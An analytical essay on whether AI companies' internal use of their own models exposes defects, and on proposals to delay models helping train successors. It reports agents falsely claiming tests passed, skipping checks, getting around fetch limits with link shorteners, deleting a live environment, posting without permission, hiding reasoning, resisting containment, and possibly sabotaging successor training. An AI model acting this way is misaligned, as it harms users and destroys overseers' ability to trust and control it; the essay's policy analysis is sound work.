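AI companies use their own models heavily. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees who each work 40 hours a week, and its agents run for six hours for every hour an employee works. The agents then run for 720,000 hours a week, or 2.88 million hours in four weeks. If some bad behaviour appears once in a million agent-hours on average, the chance that it appears at least once in those four weeks is 1 − e^(−2.88), or about 94%. The same employees using an ordinary program for 40 hours a week would need about half a year to reach 2.88 million hours.

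The users are experts, so they can often tell a fault in the model from a badly worded request. Failures matter to them because a broken experiment wastes expensive computing time and perhaps several days in a race with rival laboratories. They can also get the model fixed. A researcher who sees it fail to follow an instruction may sit near the people who train it, and can turn the failure into a test for the next version. OpenAI's Codex team has built its plans around Astra, so it is less free to switch than Digital's managers, who could work on something else if they disliked their own operating system.

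The argument also applies to some kinds of dishonesty. An agent that claims tests passed when it never ran them will deceive a researcher at the company long before it deceives a customer, so even a company that cared only about its own progress would want to fix that.

Internal use should therefore be good at exposing three kinds of defect that come up often in programming and are hard to miss. An agent may fail at using tools, as when it calls a program with the wrong options and keeps repeating the mistake. It may write code that won't compile or fails its tests. It may also ignore instructions, for example by editing a folder that the user had told it to leave alone.

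OpenAI found that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026, at several levels of difficulty. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one intervention, so researchers were evidently noticing and correcting problems. Park reports that at Anthropic, code written by agents was no more likely to be deleted or reverted than code the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the system.

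We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from staff reporting faults, since the models also improved through training and testing. Some of the successes were also on tasks that no customer has. For example, OpenAI's researchers say agents are excellent at solving problems with the company's internal research infrastructure, and one support team stopped holding its help sessions.

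Heavy use doesn't seem to have made employees complacent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report alarm about how quickly AI's power was outgrowing human control. This alarm is a reason to take employees' warnings seriously, though companies can act much more easily on a report of something the model did than on a general fear.

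### What is different about a model

Ordinary software tests rely on each input having one correct output. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, points out that this approach doesn't work for a language model, because its answer to the same question can change from one attempt to the next.

Suppose a model answers a request badly 5% of the time. An employee who gets a bad answer will probably just ask again, and 95% of the time the second answer will be fine, leaving little reason to report the first. If the employee does report it, a developer who repeats the request ten times has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing nothing wrong. But variation can also help find defects, because repeating a request, unlike repeating a test of an ordinary program, may reveal a failure that didn't occur the first time.

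Unlike a calculator, a model also has no exact specification, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a summary is too long or a refusal too cautious. In a later paper, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026), two people independently judged whether 60 answers from an AI assistant were acceptable and disagreed on one in six. An employee who dislikes an answer may attribute that to personal taste rather than a fault in the model.

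The biggest change may be the amount of work that nobody sees. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees, reading 250 words a minute, would need to read everything their agents produced in a week. Hochstein (2026) gives the results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

| Department | Hours to read a week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
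| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

At 250 words per minute, 424 hours of reading is about 6.4 million words. An engineer who spent a whole working week reading would get through less than a tenth of it. Much of this text doesn't need a human reader, because a computer can run and test the code. But some faults show up only in the text, such as when an agent writes that it skipped a check because the check kept failing.

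This weakens the argument from volume, because agents give a defect many more chances to occur inside the company but also make each occurrence easier to miss. In the earlier example, a rare behaviour had a 94% chance of appearing within four weeks. If the behaviour shows only in the text, and people read a tenth of the text, the chance that anyone sees it is only about 25%.

Agents don't help employees much in deciding what needs their attention. One Anthropic engineer compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a cut finger. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond. The share of sessions employees devoted to managing agents rather than to the work itself rose from 10% to 22%. Some employees now have one agent review another's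 output, which saves reading but may not help if both agents make the same mistake. In an earlier Anthropic survey, some employees worried about losing the skills they need to write and criticise code.

### Errors that look like good work

Even careful readers can miss errors in a model's work when it looks plausible. The best evidence on how well experts judge AI's help comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. In its trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, on well-known software projects to which they regularly contributed. After each task was defined, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI for it.

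Tasks took 19% longer when programmers were allowed to use AI. The programmers thought AI had made them faster, and their estimates of its effect were off by about 40 percentage points on average. They were experienced and doing real work on code they knew well, which makes them the kind of users the optimistic argument depends on. If such users can't tell whether a tool is speeding them up or slowing them down, they are unlikely to notice that a new model makes them 5% slower than the last one did.

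The trial measured time rather than defects, so it doesn't show that programmers overlook wrong code. It was also small, and its tools are now very old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI appeared to save time in this trial.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
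| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Same programmers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR calls the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some participants worked on something else while their agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

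AI very probably speeds up programmers now, so the slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. The second trial doesn't contradict the separate finding that programmers' sense of their speed differed from their measured speed. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

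Sottiaux's remark about productivity is the same kind of evidence as these estimates. It may be right, but a manager's impression can't show how much Astra helped or which faults it introduced.

Anthropic's comparison of deleted and reverted code is better evidence because it doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Anthropic followed the code for 90 days and also counted lines removed in bug fixes. But code with a subtle error that nobody has found yet still counts as good. In research, such an error could make a useless method look promising in an experiment, and a researcher who likes the result may be less likely to question it.

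### Flattery and rare behaviour

Users can like a defect in a model, as they did when OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made it flatter them. Programmers have some protection because tests can show that code fails even when the model praises it. They have less protection when they plan. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of those about how to do it. An overly agreeable model therefore does the most damage when it accepts a bad plan.

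Expert employees could use a flattering model every day and find it pleasant and efficient, because someone with a good plan loses little when an agent agrees with it. They might not see the harm to a beginner who wants to store customers' passwords in a spreadsheet and needs the agent to object. Employees could also enjoy the agreement for the same reasons as everyone else. There seem to be no published figures on how often staff at an AI company have reported flattery before a release, so we can't say how large this weakness in dogfooding is.

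The evidence is more mixed for rare behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. A company that looks closely at its models can evidently find unusual behaviour. But Anthropic groups the cases by type of behaviour, so it's unclear how many came from employees' everyday work and how many from tests.

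Staff can also miss faults that even slightly unusual conditions can trigger, like the Claude Code bug that appeared after an hour's pause. Adding more agents doesn't solve this if they all work on the same company's code with the same tools. They would all miss a defect that appears only in, for example, a hospital's 20-year-old booking system with Portuguese comments and no tests.

### Users in distress

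Employees' own use of a model is especially unlikely to reveal failures that hurt people in a mental health crisis. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of them had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The last row of the table applies the same rates to a company of 3,500 people, roughly the size of Anthropic in October 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

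| | Possible suicidal planning or intent | Possible psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a week | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Number among 800 million users | 1.2 million | 560,000 |
| Number among 3,500 employees | about 5 | 2 or 3 |

The estimates are rough but good enough to show the difference in scale. Such conversations are so rare that detection software could produce more false alarms than real cases if it wrongly flagged even 1 user in 500.

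Very few of these five employees a week would write about suicide to a model on a work account, because their employer might read it. The company could therefore still miss a serious fault. For their study of Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues had software classify summaries of 2,000 employee chats to measure how much time people spent managing agents. Employees who know that such studies happen have good reason not to discuss private troubles with a model at work.

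Suppose that one in 20 of those five or so employees would confide in the model at work, and that it answers one in ten of these conversations badly. The company could then expect one bad answer about every 38 weeks. If each of the 1.2 million public users had one such conversation a week, the same failure rate would give the public about 120,000 bad answers a week. Both assumptions are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even if all five or so employees confided in the model, the company would see only one bad answer every two weeks.

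For dogfooding to catch a bad answer, the employee who receives it would have to recognise it as bad and report it. Someone in a manic state may be delighted when a model agrees that they have discovered a new law of physics. Someone who is thinking about suicide is unlikely to file a bug report, and a colleague reviewing transcripts of coding sessions would never see the conversation.

A model that handles these conversations badly can still write excellent code, so the problem doesn't slow the company's research. The company has other reasons to care, including conscience, lawsuits and its reputation, but it won't discover the problem by using the model for its own work. It has to look deliberately, for example by asking clinicians to write difficult conversations and judge the model's answers.

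### Simulated users

Another way to fill such gaps is to have one model play a customer while another plays the product. For his second paper, Maiorano built simulated users, each with a job, a level of knowledge, a way of speaking, a goal and a temperament, such as sceptical or impatient. Each gives up after two to eight turns if it isn't making progress. Another model reads the whole conversation and judges whether the user got what they wanted.

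One simulated user asked which of several options had the highest score, then told the agent to apply that option to a project. The agent answered the question correctly, but in response to the instruction it only said the user could change this in the settings panel. A test that grades each reply separately could pass both, even though the option hadn't been applied.

In the final run, simulated users reached their goals in 77% of 108 conversations. Agents most often failed by pursuing the wrong objective or giving generic answers. An investigation traced many of the generic answers to a phrase written into the program, and removing the phrase cut generic answers from 40% of answers to 8%. In a separate test of 15 conversations with unplanned follow-up questions, the agent completely lost track of the conversation in four, although it had answered the first question acceptably each time.

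The 108 conversations took about 12 minutes and cost 17 cents in total. At that rate, 10,000 would cost about $16, though longer conversations or a more capable model would cost more. A company could give thousands of simulated beginners the same task overnight, or repeat a worrying conversation a thousand times to see how often it goes wrong.

Maiorano's evidence that this made the product better is weaker. The share of conversations that passed rose from 57% to 70% in about a week, but the set of conversations grew from 68 to 108 during that time. The 70% was also the highest of nine runs on the last day, and the lowest was 57%. With about 100 conversations in a run, chance could easily move the result by several points, so much of the apparent improvement may be noise. Maiorano was also testing his own method on a single product.

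The simulated users also made mistakes. They acted out of character in 21 of the 224 failures, and the company can learn nothing about its product from those. Nobody had compared the judging model's verdicts on these conversations with human judgments. The models that played the users and judged the results came from the same family, so they may have missed the same problems.

Someone also has to decide what to simulate and what to measure. Maiorano's first paper describes an automatic check that scored 38 test runs on five measures and rejected two seriously faulty builds. Maiorano found that both builds would have passed without one of those measures, which tracked whether answers cited evidence when they should.

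A company can simulate more conversations about suicide in an hour than its employees would have in years, without waiting for anyone to be hurt. But a model playing a suicidal person draws on what it has learned about how such people write. It may state its intentions clearly in the second message, while a real person might talk about homework for an hour and mention suicide in passing. A company could check for this by comparing the failures that simulated users find before a release with the ones real users run into afterwards. Maiorano leaves that comparison for future work.

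## Whether outside users should come before a model helps build its successor

Ordinary dogfooding assumes that a failure inside the firm does less harm than the same failure among customers. If an unfinished mail program crashes on an employee's laptop, one person loses an hour and the developers learn something useful. Even the email storm that stopped Microsoft's mail in 1997 was over in about two days, and it did not make the next version of Exchange worse.

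The assumption is weaker for an AI agent that can change code, data or training runs. If its permissions allow, a single mistake can delete data or stop a service that customers rely on. If the agent also helps to train a new model, its faults can end up in that model. Suppose an agent writes a program to grade a new model's answers, and the program wrongly gives full marks to any answer that claims a test passed. Training would then teach the new model to make that claim whether or not it is true, and switching off the agent afterwards would not correct the new model.

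### Damage done by firms' own agents

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let its programming agent Kiro make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that a customer-facing system was then interrupted for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro had reportedly concluded that it needed to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China.

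Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argues that the same thing could happen with any developer tool. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes the company as calling the newspaper's report of a second outage "entirely false".

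The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because the newspaper describes what the agent did and Amazon describes why it was able to do it. A person with the same excessive permissions could also have deleted the environment, but would probably have hesitated.

Amazon's internal view is harder to establish. Fortune (2026) reported that company documents about a later "trend of incidents" first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that AI was not the cause. Outsiders can't tell whether the phrase was removed because it was wrong or embarrassing.

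In the Meta case, from March 2026, an engineer asked an in-house agent about a technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its own answer there without the engineer's permission, according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it accidentally exposed a large amount of company and user data to staff who weren't authorized to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta treated it as a "Sev-1", its second-highest severity level. In *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, Knowles (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data.

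Some of the people whose data Meta exposed had presumably never heard of the agent, so an agent used only inside a company can still affect people outside it. But neither case shows that the public should have had the agent first. Amazon also offered Kiro to its customers, and their use would not have revealed a badly configured role inside Amazon. Tighter permissions, or a rule that a person must approve deletions and forum posts, would have addressed the problems more directly.

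Neither agent was helping to build its successor. The evidence about the most advanced models is more alarming but less detailed. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mills reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The count gives little indication of how serious they were.

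### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they have told the office about.

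SB 53 counts a single incident as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The failures at Amazon and Meta did far less harm than that. The law largely lets the company decide what goes in its framework, and it doesn't require anyone to wait before using a new model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Before putting the model on the market, they send the EU's AI Office a report that covers how they have used it, including any use in developing other models. Because the report isn't due until the model is about to go on the market, the model could help build its successor for months before the office reads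 about it.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to cover more of what happens inside AI companies. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about summer 2026, and that developers should improve its capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation covering risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators based inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI improves AI, and capability limits that depend on safety.

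The speed limit is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei points out that this is a matter of degree. Companies have used models for years to write code that filters training data, and he considers this unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without any human understanding or intervention. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

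He proposes a waiting period to separate the two. A significantly more capable model would not be allowed to help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. He doesn't want to stop AI development altogether, because he believes that authoritarian states might then get ahead, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

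Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not apply it to research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that safety and security work can go ahead during that time. The wording also seems to let Anthropic use the model for accounting or legal work, so the company could still dogfood it in the ordinary sense during those two weeks.

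The gap between 14 and 60 days reflects the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed the main stage of training for its next model from November until at least January, and delayed the full internal deployment of another model.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to give median estimates of how much time a waiting period would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

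| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The estimates are very uncertain, and their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation because they come from the same model. Lifland also assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which he considers generous. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

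The waiting period is meant to slow things down, and people will find defects during it only if somebody uses or examines the model. Amodei's other proposals would provide some of that examination. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the public should provide it.

### Patel's amendment

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, December 2026), Patel supports the waiting period but proposes that the public must be using the model while it runs. No company could use a model to build its successor until the public had had it for at least 90 days. His argument has five steps:

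1. Using a model to build its successor is the most dangerous thing a company can do with it, because a disloyal model could poison the successor's training data or leave hidden ways for it to escape.
2. The problems a company must solve before releasing a model to the public are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model build its successor.
3. A model that is too dangerous for the public is therefore too dangerous for this kind of research.
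4. Without a rule, companies will keep their best models to themselves for longer, because releasing them takes more and more trouble and matters less than winning the race to superintelligence.
5. Public use would help companies improve alignment, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, keep power from concentrating in one company, and make the race less intense.

The first three steps are a reply to people who think the best models are too dangerous to release. The last two are reasons to think a rule would do some good. Someone could reject step 2 and still think outsiders would find defects the company had missed.

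Patel would not require companies to release every model they train, and he would let them take the time to build safeguards first. He would also let the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to speed up their own work. As an example, he says Anthropic should be able to use its Mythos model for research only if Fable, which he treats as the public counterpart, has also been released.

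### Is public safety a subset of research safety?

Step 2 is too strong. A company that releases a model to the public has to deal with children, people in a mental health crisis, and strangers who may spend weeks looking for wording that gets past the model's refusals. None of these people has access to the company's research computers.

Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in every 10,000 attempts to get help with a weapon, and that members of the public would make 50,000 attempts while the company's researchers would make none. About five of the public's attempts would succeed, so the model would be unsafe to release but, as far as this danger goes, safe to use inside the company.

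Patel argues that if a company's monitors (programs that watch for dangerous behaviour) can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch agents sabotaging the next model. This is a reasonable warning, but a monitor could do well at one task and badly at the other, because recognising a dangerous subject in a stranger's conversation is different from recognising a deliberate flaw in code that looks fine.

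His conclusion is much stronger when a company withholds a model because it can't control it. Mills's sources said that recent advances had made some internal models difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. If so, keeping them internal protects the public from some harms but leaves them where they could do the most damage to the next generation of models. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded part of this, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

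So it matters why a company is withholding a model. Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Parekh says the pause will last until the company's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improve. That is mainly a worry about outside users, so it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic's researchers shouldn't use the models.

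During the pause, Anthropic's own rule would let a new model start helping to build its successor on the fifteenth day, even if Anthropic never released the model to the public. Under Patel's rule, the model could not start until 90 days after Anthropic ended the pause.

### What the public would add

The public would add a great deal of use. In the earlier example, a company's 3,000 employees run agents for 720,000 hours a week, or about 9.3 million hours in 90 days. If some bad behaviour appears once in 100 million agent-hours, the chance that it appears in that time is about 9%. If 10 million customers each run an agent for an hour a week, they use it for about 129 million hours in 90 days, and the chance is 72%, though somebody would still have to notice the behaviour.

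Customers would also bring kinds of work that no AI company does itself. The problems with Google Buzz and GPT-4o became apparent within days of release. Ninety days is more than enough time to find problems like these, but some defects take longer to appear. CrowdStrike's customers ran its faulty sensor for nearly five months before anything triggered the fault.

Releasing a model to more customers doesn't test it under conditions that none of them has. An agent at an AI company may be able to edit the program that grades the next model, or choose which experiments get scarce computing time. Hardly any customer has a comparable training run, so a fault that appears only in one would have almost no chance to show up, even among a billion users. Outside use can still expose problems that employees seldom meet, such as those of distressed teenagers.

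Patel's second concession widens this gap. If the public version refuses advanced AI research, 90 days of public use will include none of the activity that the rule is supposed to make safer. The public version would also have different safeguards from the researchers' version, and might be a noticeably different model. Anthropic's trouble with Claude Code in early 2026 showed that even small differences between the internal and public versions can hide a fault from the people looking for it.

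Still, public use is relevant to research. Many customers write code with agents, and an agent that falsely tells them it ran the tests would probably mislead a researcher too. Public use should be a decent check on habits that a model carries from one kind of work to another, such as exaggerating success, ignoring restrictions or doing more than anyone asked. It would be unlikely to catch a model that behaves badly only when it detects that it is working on its successor.

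Outside users are also independent of the company. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety. If an employee complains internally about a new model, a manager can overrule the complaint without anyone outside hearing of it. A customer can publish a transcript, and then other people can try the same request and the company has to explain itself, even if it disagrees. This benefit doesn't depend on customers' work resembling research, and it may be the best reason for some version of Patel's rule.

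### What early release would cost

Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Patel's amendment yet, so the main objections come from the wider debate about releasing powerful models.

Misuse is the most serious risk. A company can withdraw a model that turns out to help people build weapons or break into computers, but it can't take back what those people have already learned or stolen. Ordinary staged release works because the first customers to find a defect usually suffer a limited loss, such as a crash, and everyone else gets the fix. With misuse, the first person to find a weakness may want to exploit it. Patel would let companies build safeguards before release, but that doesn't help much if nobody yet knows how to make them good enough, as some of the staff who spoke to Mills believe.

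According to Patel, releasing a model also requires classifiers, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud providers, legal advice and extra training for everyday tasks. He observes that a model that only helps with research doesn't need to be good at making slides. If this work took two months, his 90-day rule would mean a wait of about five months. He regards the delay as good for humanity, and anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast will probably agree. But the engineers who design features such as slide-making might otherwise have worked on safety.

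A company that adopted the rule alone would fall behind, so Patel wants it to apply to the whole industry. Foreign companies would be harder to include. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the leading American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A five-month wait would use up much of that lead, although the laboratories would lose less than five months of progress because they would continue research with the previous model.

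The rule could also make companies release models too early. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it gave up any revenue from the release. Under Patel's rule, it would also have had to give up using the model to build better ones. Patel would say this is right for a model that had done badly on alignment tests. But a manager with a borderline model would have two reasons to release it, since every week of extra caution would delay both the company's revenue and its research.

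### Testing before any internal use

Some proposals would have a model examined, without a public release, before it does research. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a researcher suggests requiring a minimum of ten days of safety testing, possibly rising to 90, before employees can use a model. This is stricter than Amodei's waiting period because it would block every internal use except safety testing. The company could continue to train the model in the meantime.

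Before the wait began, the company would send an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Any change to the weights would change the hash, so the auditor could check that employees received the same model the company had tested. Such a check would have detected the "one little change" that the engineer at Digital made to some installation software after testing it.

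But a hash of the weights doesn't cover the rest of an agent. All three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 were to settings, instructions or the program around the model, so an auditor who compared only the weights would have missed them. Amazon's badly configured role was also outside the model. A firm also has to record an agent's instructions, tools and permissions to know which agent it has tested.

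Companies could also give a new model to selected outsiders, such as hospitals, universities and software firms, before using it for research. These testers would use it for varied work, with much less risk of misuse than in a public release. But there would be far fewer of them, so they would miss more of the rare problems. They would also depend on the company for access, which might make them less willing to criticise it.

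### Evaluators inside the company

A small number of outsiders can learn more if they see what employees see. Parekh compares Amodei's embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from the evaluation organisation METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

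OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had agreed on a scope of work with each of four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Whether they are independent enough will depend on how often OpenAI asks for delays and how long those delays last.

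Six people can't replace millions of users or read more than a small fraction of what Anthropic's agents write, so they are unlikely to come across a rare fault by chance. They also can't be expected to find out how a model treats a confused beginner.

Evaluators with access to internal records can investigate things that customers never see. They could check whether employees had warned about a model, who read the warnings and what the company did about them. They could also find out whether an agent had permission to edit the code that grades its successor, and whether anyone had reviewed its changes. At Amazon, they could have asked why the reference to AI disappeared from the documents.

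According to The Straits Times, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This is one example of what this access can reveal. Customers could not have measured that speedup by using the models, whether for 90 days or a year.
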